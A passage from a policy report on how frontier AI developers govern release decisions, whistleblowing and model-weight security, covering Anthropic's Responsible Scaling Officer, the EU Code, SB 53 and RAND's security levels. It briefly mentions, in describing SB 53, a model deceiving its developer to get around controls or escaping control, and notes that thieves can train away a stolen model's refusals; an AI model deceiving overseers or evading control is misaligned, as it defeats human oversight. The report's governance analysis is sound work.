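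The other three developers have published less. Microsoft relies on its existing board oversight and internal audit to supervise the executives who make the decisions. Meta doesn't say which senior staff make the final decision, and xAI doesn't say who settles a disagreement between a risk owner and someone who wants to release a model.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
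|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Internal specialists, with comments from staff | Chief executive and RSO | Board, through its general authority; board and Trust must approve some reports |
| OpenAI (2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who test the model and plan the response | One or more councils | Not specified |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or delegates | Board, in general terms |
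| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | Senior decision-makers | Not specified |
| xAI (2025) | Owner of each risk | Not specified | Not specified |

None of these arrangements works if people can bypass it. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India two years earlier without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The test took place before any company had published a framework, but it is still a useful warning because the board already existed and its approval was supposed to be mandatory.

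### What the EU Code asks for

The EU Code treats the division of responsibility as a subject in its own right. Its eighth commitment, in the text that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires Signatories to define who manages systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". Measure 8.1 divides the job into four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** means supervising the company's whole process for assessing and reducing risk.
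- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping the people who manage the risks and checking on how they do it.
- **Assurance** means giving the board, or another suitable independent body, evidence about whether the process is adequate.

Signatories must divide these responsibilities across five levels, as suits their structure: the board or another independent body, senior executives, operational teams, any internal auditors, and any external auditors.

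The drafters let companies choose their own arrangement but described one that counts as good enough. In that arrangement, a board committee or an independent council oversees risk management. Executives who run risky activities, such as the head of research or the head of product, are responsible for the risks and delegate narrower responsibilities to the managers below them. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring, and must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk. A head of internal audit or someone similar provides assurance, with outside help where appropriate.

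The Code's provisions are simpler for smaller companies. A single board member can take the main responsibility for oversight, and one executive should handle support and monitoring. The Code does not repeat the rule about separation for these companies.

The most demanding part is the separation rule, under which the head of research can still make decisions and own the risk but can't also check the argument that a model is safe. Someone who runs research benefits when a model ships on time, and so has a reason to accept a weak argument. An executive with no stake in the schedule is freer to reject it.

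Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to these people: staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Computing power is an unusual subject for a corporate governance rule, but safety teams need it to test large models, and they compete for it with the researchers who train those models. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share. A Signatory that treated its risk staff the same way would struggle to show that it had met Measure 8.2.

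### Three lines of defence

The Code's scheme closely resembles the "three lines of defence", a model that banks and other large companies have used for decades to organise risk management. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), by Jonas Schuett of GovAI, describes how AI developers could use the model.

In an AI company, the first line is the research and product teams, whose ordinary work creates the risk and who are responsible for managing it. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who advise the first line, set standards and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board, not to the executives whose work it examines.

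| Line | Responsibility in the Code | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ownership | Head of research or product |
| Second | Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer |
| Third | Assurance | Head of internal audit |
| Board, above all three | Oversight | Risk or audit committee |

Schuett expects three benefits. A company that maps its risks onto the lines can find risks that nobody covers, its existing practices should work better because somebody checks them, and the board no longer depends on executives for information about what executives are doing. In a later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that the third line is especially worth building because a board that relies on management for information may misjudge how much risk the company is taking.

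There is little evidence that the model works. Many large banks used some version of it before the 2008 financial crisis. In some of them, the second line lacked the status to challenge profitable traders, and the first line assumed that catching mistakes was somebody else's job. Both failures could also occur at an AI company. The model also depends on second-line specialists understanding the risk as well as the people creating it, which is hard to achieve when few people have the relevant expertise and most of them work in research.

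### How the RSO measures up

Anthropic's officer does both first-line and second-line work. Approving a deployment is a first-line task, because it means taking responsibility for the risk. Overseeing compliance with the company's policy, checking that the work has enough resources and handling reports of breaches are second-line tasks. In the arrangement the Code describes, different executives would do these jobs.

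Anthropic's RSOs have also held other senior roles. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, was chief technology officer when the company announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan would take over from him as RSO. Kaplan, also a co-founder, is chief science officer. That title doesn't prove that he has responsibility for research, but it would be surprising if he had none. On the natural reading of the Code, an RSO who also holds that job is not separate enough to be the monitoring executive described in it.

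Anthropic may still be complying with the Code. A Signatory that departs from the Code's sample arrangement loses only the presumption of compliance, and must then show that its own arrangement makes responsibilities clear. Anthropic could also assign the monitoring role to someone else for the purposes of the Code and keep the RSO as the risk owner. The Code requires each company to describe its division of responsibility in the framework it provides to the EU's AI Office, so the Office can at least ask about the arrangement.

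The officer's financial position is harder to defend. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, although each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. Anthropic bars organisations that review its Risk Reports from having any financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers from having close personal relationships with anyone who works there. It has no such rule for the officer who approves the reports. This is normal for an executive, and a founder's wealth may depend as much on avoiding a disaster as on shipping the next model. But however conscientious the officer is, someone with such a stake can't serve as an independent check.

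It is also unclear who can overrule the officer. A Risk Report needs approval from both the chief executive and the RSO, so read literally, the policy gives each a veto. Anthropic has not published a rule for what happens when they disagree. It has promised to maintain the post, but not to keep an officer who refuses to approve a report, and the policy doesn't require the board's consent to replace the officer. The board could intervene, but its members include Dario Amodei, who as chief executive has already approved the report, and its chair, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president.

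By giving the post to a co-founder, Anthropic has in effect chosen authority and expertise over independence. A chief risk officer hired from outside would depend on the chief executive for the job. A co-founder with a large stake and a share in the founders' joint vote is much harder to push aside, and probably knows the models better than a professional risk manager would.

OpenAI has had more turnover in its nearest equivalent, the head of preparedness, who leads the team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Aleksander Mądry led the team from its start in October 2023 until OpenAI moved him to other work in July 2024. In December 2025 Altman publicly advertised for a new head. The Safety Advisory Group could continue working in the meantime, which is an argument for giving the job to a committee.

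DeepMind has an overlap like Anthropic's. Shane Legg, who has led its AGI Safety Council, is a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 has only a short provision on internal governance. Mayer Brown (2025) lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover, and the ninth is internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out the other processes. The law doesn't require a committee, an officer or a role for the board.

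New York's and Illinois's laws follow the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core requirements of the three laws as substantially the same. None of the three laws requires a company to appoint a named safety officer.

Two earlier bills, California's vetoed SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, went further and would have required developers to make designated senior staff responsible for compliance. New York has since rewritten its act to resemble the law California enacted.

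From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer in the state to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the law's requirements. The law doesn't directly order the company to designate anyone, but a company that had not would risk a bad report, part of which it would have to publish. Because the law includes the word "empowerment", the auditor can also ask whether the responsible person has ever been able to stop anything.

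These laws also give some legal force to commitments that companies choose to make. Illinois requires developers to comply with their own published frameworks, so a company that included a responsible officer in its framework and then left the post empty could be in breach. This creates an awkward incentive for companies to commit to less. A commitment's legal force also depends on which document contains it. Anthropic's commitment to maintain an RSO is in its voluntary policy, while the company handles SB 53 in a separate document.

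### Should the law require a named officer?

The main argument for requiring a responsible officer is that when several committees share responsibility, it can be hard to tell who is accountable. If a company releases a dangerous model, a regulator needs to know who approved the release and what that person had read. An officer who expects to be asked will probably read more carefully. The requirement would add little burden, because the law would cover only a handful of large companies and several of them already have someone in a similar position.

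European privacy law already has a similar role. The General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who reports directly to the highest level of management. The organisation may not tell the officer how to do the job, dismiss them for doing it, or give them duties that conflict with it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict can arise if the officer also decides why and how the organisation processes personal data. By analogy, a safety officer shouldn't also decide which models to build.

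A company could appoint a responsible officer with a grand title and no power, then blame that person when something went wrong. A data protection officer, for example, can advise and complain but can't stop a project. A single post may also suit some developers badly. At Google, where one model goes into many products run by different divisions, a council with members from each division might notice more than a single officer could. Requiring strict independence might also exclude the few people with both the technical knowledge and the standing to refuse a chief executive.

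These are good reasons not to copy Anthropic's officer role into law as it stands, but weaker reasons to require nothing, because most of them concern giving one person the wrong job. A narrower rule could let companies decide who approves a release, and require only that someone outside research and product reviews the approvals, can take concerns directly to the board, and can't be dismissed without the board's agreement. A co-founder who leads research could still approve a model, but the chief executive alone couldn't remove the reviewer for objecting.

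## Reporting breaches and protecting employees who speak out

Officers and boards can act only on breaches they hear about. A skipped test leaves little trace outside the company, so the first person to notice it is likely to be an engineer who works for the people responsible. Several developers have promised employees a safe way to report breaches, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to provide one. Both the promises and the law concern how a company is run, since a developer could punish a whistleblower even in a year when it trained no models.

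An employee's protection depends heavily on what kind of rule the company has broken. Employees who report a breach of the law usually have rights that a court will enforce, but those who report a breach of a voluntary policy may have only their employer's promise to protect them, even if that breach is more dangerous.

### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

Anthropic makes its main promises about reporting in the RSP. It sets out the procedure in a short companion document, the RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy, which it published in December 2025 and revised in February 2026.

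An employee who suspects a breach can start with an informal question or go straight to a formal report. An informal conversation doesn't trigger an investigation, and an employee who is reassured by one and takes the matter no further has not made a report under the policy.

Anthropic staff can send a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. The hotline runs on software from an outside supplier, NAVEX, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises insiders at AI companies. The system gives the reporter a random password, which they can use to log in again, add documents and answer questions anonymously. Anyone can open the hotline's web page, so an employee can use it from a personal device or after leaving the company.

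Reports of breaches go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) by default, but Anthropic must also offer the option of reporting to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the RSO. The company has promised to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and keep a record of the report and its findings. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public, so it could fix the breach without announcing it.

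The weakest point is the RSO's position, because the same person approves decisions about models, interprets the policy and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Many serious complaints would be about decisions that the RSO approved, and the RSO could answer some of them by reinterpreting the policy. If a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. But the RSP doesn't bar the RSO from seeing such a report, and it doesn't define when a complaint about a decision the RSO approved counts as a complaint about the RSO's conduct.

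In the version that AIWI read in December 2025, reports about the RSO went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She is also on the board, so sending a report to her would satisfy the current rule too. But she and the present RSO are both co-founders, so an employee might reasonably want the option of reporting to a director chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The policy is also narrow, covering only breaches of the RSP. Other Anthropic policies cover other misconduct, but the company had not published them when AIWI wrote. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two more channels for safety matters: an alert system for emergencies involving harmful use, and an internal forum for suggesting improvements.

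### What other developers have published

OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. That October it became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. The current version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), covers contractors as well as employees. In it, OpenAI assures both groups that they may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company first.

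OpenAI sorts reports into two kinds. "Misconduct" includes breaches of the law and intentional breaches of the company's AI safety policies. The company aims to acknowledge these reports within two business days, assigns an investigator, and normally updates the reporter within 30 days. "AI Safety Concerns" include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, weak safeguards and gaps in testing. For these, the Compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

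The division is sensible because many arguments about safety are disagreements over judgement, and a company that investigated each one as possible misconduct would discourage people from arguing. But whether staff ran a required test is a question of fact. Under OpenAI's policy, a deliberate omission is misconduct, while an accidental one may get only the lighter review unless it also breaks a law. The employee who discovers the omission often won't know whether it was deliberate.

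OpenAI's policy covers almost any safety concern, a wider range than Anthropic's. But Anthropic promises to investigate every formal report, and OpenAI promises less than that for most concerns.

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. It found that the revision at least partly addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the 2024 version. AIWI still could not tell how independent the Compliance team was from executives and company lawyers, and it found no way for someone who reported a concern to appeal the outcome.

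At that time xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which records developers' answers to a survey, xAI reported that it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Even if a private policy is good, outsiders can't check it against the law, and people considering a job at the company can't compare it with other companies' policies.

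### Contracts that silence staff

A reporting channel is less useful to employees who can be penalised under their contracts for talking. Nearly every technology company uses confidentiality clauses, which forbid staff to reveal the company's private information. Non-disparagement clauses forbid staff to criticise the company, even if they mention only public information. Companies most often ask for non-disparagement clauses when someone leaves, in return for severance pay or as part of settling a dispute.

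OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses became a public issue in May 2024, when Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company began to remove the terms and released most former employees from them.

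On June 4, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* lists the four principles that they asked AI companies to accept:

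- Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or retaliate against people for such criticism.
- Staff would have a verifiable, anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent organisations.
- Staff could discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against staff who disclosed confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

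In its reply, OpenAI agreed on the need for rigorous debate and pointed to its hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported.

In July, whistleblowers took the dispute to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US financial law. They complained that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff for taking concerns to federal regulators. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, the complaint also alleged that the agreements made workers give up their right to the rewards the government pays for some tips. This was a more serious charge than the one in May, because a company may have some legitimate interest in discouraging former staff from insulting it in public but has none in keeping evidence from the authorities.

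Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its past severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses with no exception for safety concerns. It promised not to enforce them against people who raised such concerns, and that October it added a related commitment to its RSP.

In the current version, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current, former or prospective employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. It may still offer agreements with a non-disparagement clause, but the clause must let people raise safety concerns and disclose that it exists. The second condition responds directly to events at OpenAI, where the secrecy of such terms helped keep them from the public for years.

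Anthropic's promise does not change ordinary confidentiality duties. A former employee may say that Anthropic's safety work is inadequate, but might breach a contract by publishing the test results that prove it. The promise largely meets the letter's first principle. Neither Anthropic's RSP nor OpenAI's general policy includes the fourth, which would protect someone who published confidential evidence as a last resort.

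### What Measure 8.3 of the EU Code requires

The EU Code deals with whistleblowers in Measure 8.3, on "healthy risk culture". In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories must promote such a culture and take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way.

Seven items follow, which the drafters introduce as "examples of indicators" and join with "and/or". Three concern leadership, open challenge and incentives. The other four concern speaking up:

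- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

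None of these is a separate duty. A Signatory that forgot its annual notice would not breach Measure 8.3 for that reason alone, and one that ran no surveys could point to other signs of a healthy culture. CSET therefore goes too far when it describes the notice and the ban on retaliation as things that companies must do. Non-retaliation was a separate commitment in the third draft of the Code, of March 2025, so the final version is clearly weaker on this point.

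The indicators still have some force. If a company had sacked an employee for contacting the AI Office, the Office could hardly accept that the company was promoting a healthy risk culture. The indicators on surveys and active use are also better tests than most of the companies' promises, because they concern whether a reporting channel works in practice. They would be more useful if Signatories had to publish the results.

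### The Whistleblower Directive and the AI Office

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive provides binding protection in Europe, and the Code does not change it. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and has applied since August 2, 2026.

The Directive protects employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders and suppliers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the reporter's actions. Reporters need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers. They can report inside the company or go directly to an authority. They can also go public in limited circumstances, as OpenAI explains in the European appendix to its policy. These include cases where an authority has failed to act in time or where the reporter reasonably believes that the danger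 to the public is imminent.

The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter nevertheless thought these protections insufficient. In a statement issued with the final text in July 2025, they cited the "limitations of current legal protections" and asked the AI Office to open its own whistleblower channel. They did not list the limitations, but the features they asked for indicate what was missing: response deadlines, rules on when a whistleblower may go public, clarity about disclosing trade secrets, and a way to communicate anonymously.

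The Directive was designed around national authorities. It requires member states to set up reporting channels, acknowledge reports and reply within a fixed period. The rules on the most capable AI models are unusual because an EU body, the AI Office, enforces them. Someone who reports to an EU body can qualify for protection from retaliation, but the deadlines for national authorities don't automatically apply to that body.

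In November 2025, the AI Office opened a channel for reporting suspected breaches anonymously in any official EU language. People who report can then receive updates and answer questions through a secure inbox, which met the chairs' request for anonymous communication. But for the first eight months, people who used the channel could not rely on the Directive to protect them for reporting a breach of the AI Act, because Article 87 did not yet apply.

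The Directive leaves two gaps. It protects people who report breaches, so it may not cover someone who reports a dangerous practice that complies with the AI Act. Also, most frontier researchers work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but would struggle to use European employment law against an American employer.

### SB 53, from the statute

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its whistleblower rules in the state's Labor Code, separate from the rules on frameworks and transparency. The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, must also run an anonymous reporting channel.

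The statute gives the strongest rights to a "covered employee", meaning someone whose job includes judging, controlling or responding to the risk of critical safety incidents. Critical safety incidents include theft of model weights that causes injury or loss of property, loss of control over a model that causes injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

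It is unclear how many people the definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, since they all help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading might include only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, in which case the first employee to learn whether they are covered will already have made a report.

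A covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

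This is a demanding standard for someone deciding whether to risk a career. As the Institute points out, it excludes a danger to 49 people if read literally. It also excludes a large cyberattack in which a person directs the model. But the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

The statute protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. It does not protect reports to the press. It also bans any contract or company policy that prevents a covered employee from making protected reports. Anthropic's voluntary promise is broader than the law in this respect because it covers public criticism.

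The internal channel must accept anonymous reports. The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer also go to a board member, but the policy has no equivalent rule excluding the accused person. In January 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative found that OpenAI's policy did not commit the company to the monthly updates or the quarterly sharing, although OpenAI may do both in practice.

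An employee may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a problem, but the section protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under this section if the company punished them. The statute also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report.

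The statute helps the employee if a dispute reaches court. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other penalty. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order temporary relief before the trial, and must consider how the case might deter other employees from speaking out. The company may also have to pay the employee's legal fees.

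A large developer that ignores its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the maximum state fine for punishing the employee who reported it is $10,000, according to the Institute. The main deterrent to retaliation is therefore the employee's own lawsuit, which leaves the cost and risk of enforcement with someone who may have just lost their job.

Employees outside the covered group have some protection. California's general whistleblower law applies to all employees in the state and protects reports of any violation of law, including violations of SB 53. A product engineer is therefore protected when reporting that the company broke its legally required framework, but not when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Contractors generally have neither protection. Legislators amended the bill to remove them, according to the California Assembly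 Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The omission is serious because AI companies hire outsiders to attack their models and test them for dangerous abilities.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions. The state's general whistleblower law narrows this gap. It covers contractors and former employees, has no 50-person threshold, and protects reports of illegality or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence.

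The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's whistleblower provisions take effect in January 2027 and include an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries. California's SB 53 already requires all three, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as going beyond California's approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (May 2026) follows California's wording on them almost exactly.

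The amendment lets covered employees also report to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the law. It also changes the Illinois Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation against any employee, covered or not, who in good faith discloses a violation of the new law. LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*, confirms that the bill the legislature sent to the governor kept this change. Good faith is an easier test for an employee to meet than California's reasonable cause.

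Illinois's general law, which matters at least as much, already protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to health or safety, whether or not the employer has broken a law. An employee outside the safety team can therefore be protected in Illinois for a report that would not be protected in California. However, few frontier researchers work in Illinois, so California's narrower rules will apply in most cases.

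A federal law would remove much of this variation. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan co-sponsors. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement, back pay and damages, and no contract could waive those rights. Congress had not enacted the bill as of AIWI's January 2026 review.

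The bill would be particularly useful to people who report inside their companies. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that employees who report only internally, and not to the SEC, can't use the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank financial reform act. Employees who follow their company's advice to raise problems internally first can therefore have less protection under that law than those who go straight to the SEC.

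### If an engineer finds a skipped evaluation

Suppose an engineer learns that a developer has released a model without running a biological-weapons evaluation it had promised to run. Nobody has been hurt, but without the evaluation, nobody knows whether the model is dangerous.

At Anthropic, the engineer could file a formal report if the promise was part of the RSP, and the company would have to investigate. At OpenAI, the engineer could report noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework and would probably get the lighter review, unless someone had skipped the test on purpose or the omission broke a law. Both companies promise not to retaliate. If either retaliated, the engineer's position in court would depend on whether a statute protects people who report such an omission or the danger from it.

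| Where the engineer works | The test is in the framework that the law requires | The test is only in a voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|
| California | The omission breaks SB 53, and any employee can report it to the government or a superior | The omission alone breaks no law; a covered employee needs evidence of a catastrophic danger |
| New York, from 2027 | The omission breaks the RAISE Act, and the general law protects employees and contractors who report it | The engineer needs evidence of a substantial and specific danger |
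| Illinois | The omission breaks the law only from 2028, when the duty to follow a framework begins | Any employee can report a substantial and specific danger |
| European Union | The Directive protects a report if the omission breaches the AI Act's duty to evaluate models | The same test applies, whatever the company's policy promises |
| Anywhere in the US, if Congress passes the federal bill | No federal law requires the test, so the engineer needs evidence of a danger | The same |

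The protection in the right-hand column has a serious weakness. To qualify, the engineer generally needs reason to believe the model is dangerous, but the best evidence of that would have come from the test the company skipped. A duty to follow a published framework solves this problem, because the engineer only has to show that the company did not do what it promised.

Skipping the same test can therefore be illegal at one company and only a broken promise at another, depending on which document contains the test. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate document from the RSP, so breaching the RSP does not automatically violate California law, although the company may well include the same test in both documents. A Signatory that breaches the EU Code isn't automatically breaking the law either, since it may be able to show that it complied with the AI Act in another way.

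A voluntary promise can become legally important if the company misleads people about it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If the company announced that it had completed all its planned evaluations, the engineer could report the announcement as a violation, even though skipping the test was lawful. The statute exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, so the engineer would have a much stronger case if they could show that managers knew about the skipped test.

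The engineer does not have to classify the documents correctly. California protects an employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, even if it didn't. But an employee who hasn't looked into the difference may find it hard to show reasonable cause, so it would be wise to see a lawyer before reporting.

### Evidence that people use the channels

The public has very little evidence about how the channels work. In December 2025, AIWI found that no AI company regularly published how many reports it received or what happened to them. Anthropic had given METR some information about use of its channel, but only informally, during a review of the RSP. In its noncompliance policy, Anthropic promises to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews, which AIWI considered a first among frontier developers.

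AIWI, which is campaigning for companies to publish their policies, also writes that it has evidence that many AI employees "don't know, understand, or trust" their companies' policies. Its campaign page gives no figure, and AIWI is an advocacy group that wants the policies to change. The finding is still plausible, because no frontier developer had published a policy until late 2024.

Figures from the financial industry are better, but easy to misread. AIWI cites SEC data in which 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95 per cent of those in documented retaliation cases. These figures suggest that internal reporters run a greater risk of retaliation, but they don't prove that internal channels are dangerous. If most people report internally first, most victims of retaliation will have done so too, and an employer can't easily punish a reporter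 it doesn't know about. The figures also leave out everyone whose employer fixed the problem quietly, so they don't show how great the risk is.

The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, especially those that company lawyers run, because the lawyers must act for the company. In AI safety, following this advice could delay a fix, since a regulator may need months to understand a missing evaluation that a colleague could run in a week. A channel outside the legal department that reports directly to the board would make it easier for employees to choose between reporting internally and going to a regulator.

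Most of the known cases became public through the press. The closest real example of a skipped check is Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the "Right to Warn" letter, described to the New York Times. California's new law would not clearly protect a current employee who gave a newspaper a similar account today, because it covers reports to the authorities and within the company but not to a newspaper.

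Retaliation can be hard to establish. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its long-term safety team, in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said that part of the reason was a memo he had sent to the board warning about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to the dismissal, and outsiders can't settle the matter from these accounts. Under SB 53, if a covered employee showed that such a memo had contributed to their dismissal, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

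Better figures should start to appear in January 2027, when California's Attorney General must begin publishing anonymised annual totals of the reports it has reviewed from covered employees. The totals will not include reports that stay inside the companies, which are probably the majority. They will also be hard to interpret at first, because a low number could mean either that developers are following their frameworks or that their employees are afraid to report.

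## Security programmes

A security programme costs a large company much more than an officer's post or a hotline, both of which cost very little. It needs specialist staff, and it also slows research and changes how everyone works. It is the clearest example of a mixed duty, because a dangerous model triggers it but much of the work concerns laptops, offices, suppliers and employees.

### Why stolen weights defeat other safeguards

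Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), knows its basic structure and can rent enough computing power can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), puts the cost of running a stolen model like GPT-4 at less than half a cent for every 750 words or so, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

Most protections against misuse run on the developer's own servers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes filters that scan users' prompts and the model's answers, and block help with biological weapons. Other systems look for suspicious patterns afterwards, and the company can close a user's account. None of these protections work on a stolen copy running on someone else's machines. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but a thief can probably remove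 these refusals with a little more training.

A developer can't take back a leaked copy of a model. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A company can therefore test a model properly, add every safeguard its framework requires, and still lose the benefit of that work if one employee's laptop is compromised.

### RAND's five levels

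RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and defined five security levels (SLs) by the attacker each should stop. These levels have since become the common vocabulary for discussing weight security. The sizes and budgets below come from RAND's definitions of attackers, as reprinted in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

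| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Insider-threat programme, approval by several people before access to weights |
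| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a fully isolated network, personal protection for executives |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND stressed that extra spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another. Excellent software security won't protect the weights if a burglar can walk into the server room, or if a researcher has left a second copy somewhere less secure. The duty to protect the weights therefore applies across the whole company.

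The levels are rough, especially at the top. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on defending against states ranged from thinking SL3 measures would be enough to thinking no system could seriously hinder the best attackers. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with the technology then available. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published since then, is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres, but much work remains before anyone could build a data centre that meets them.

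### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

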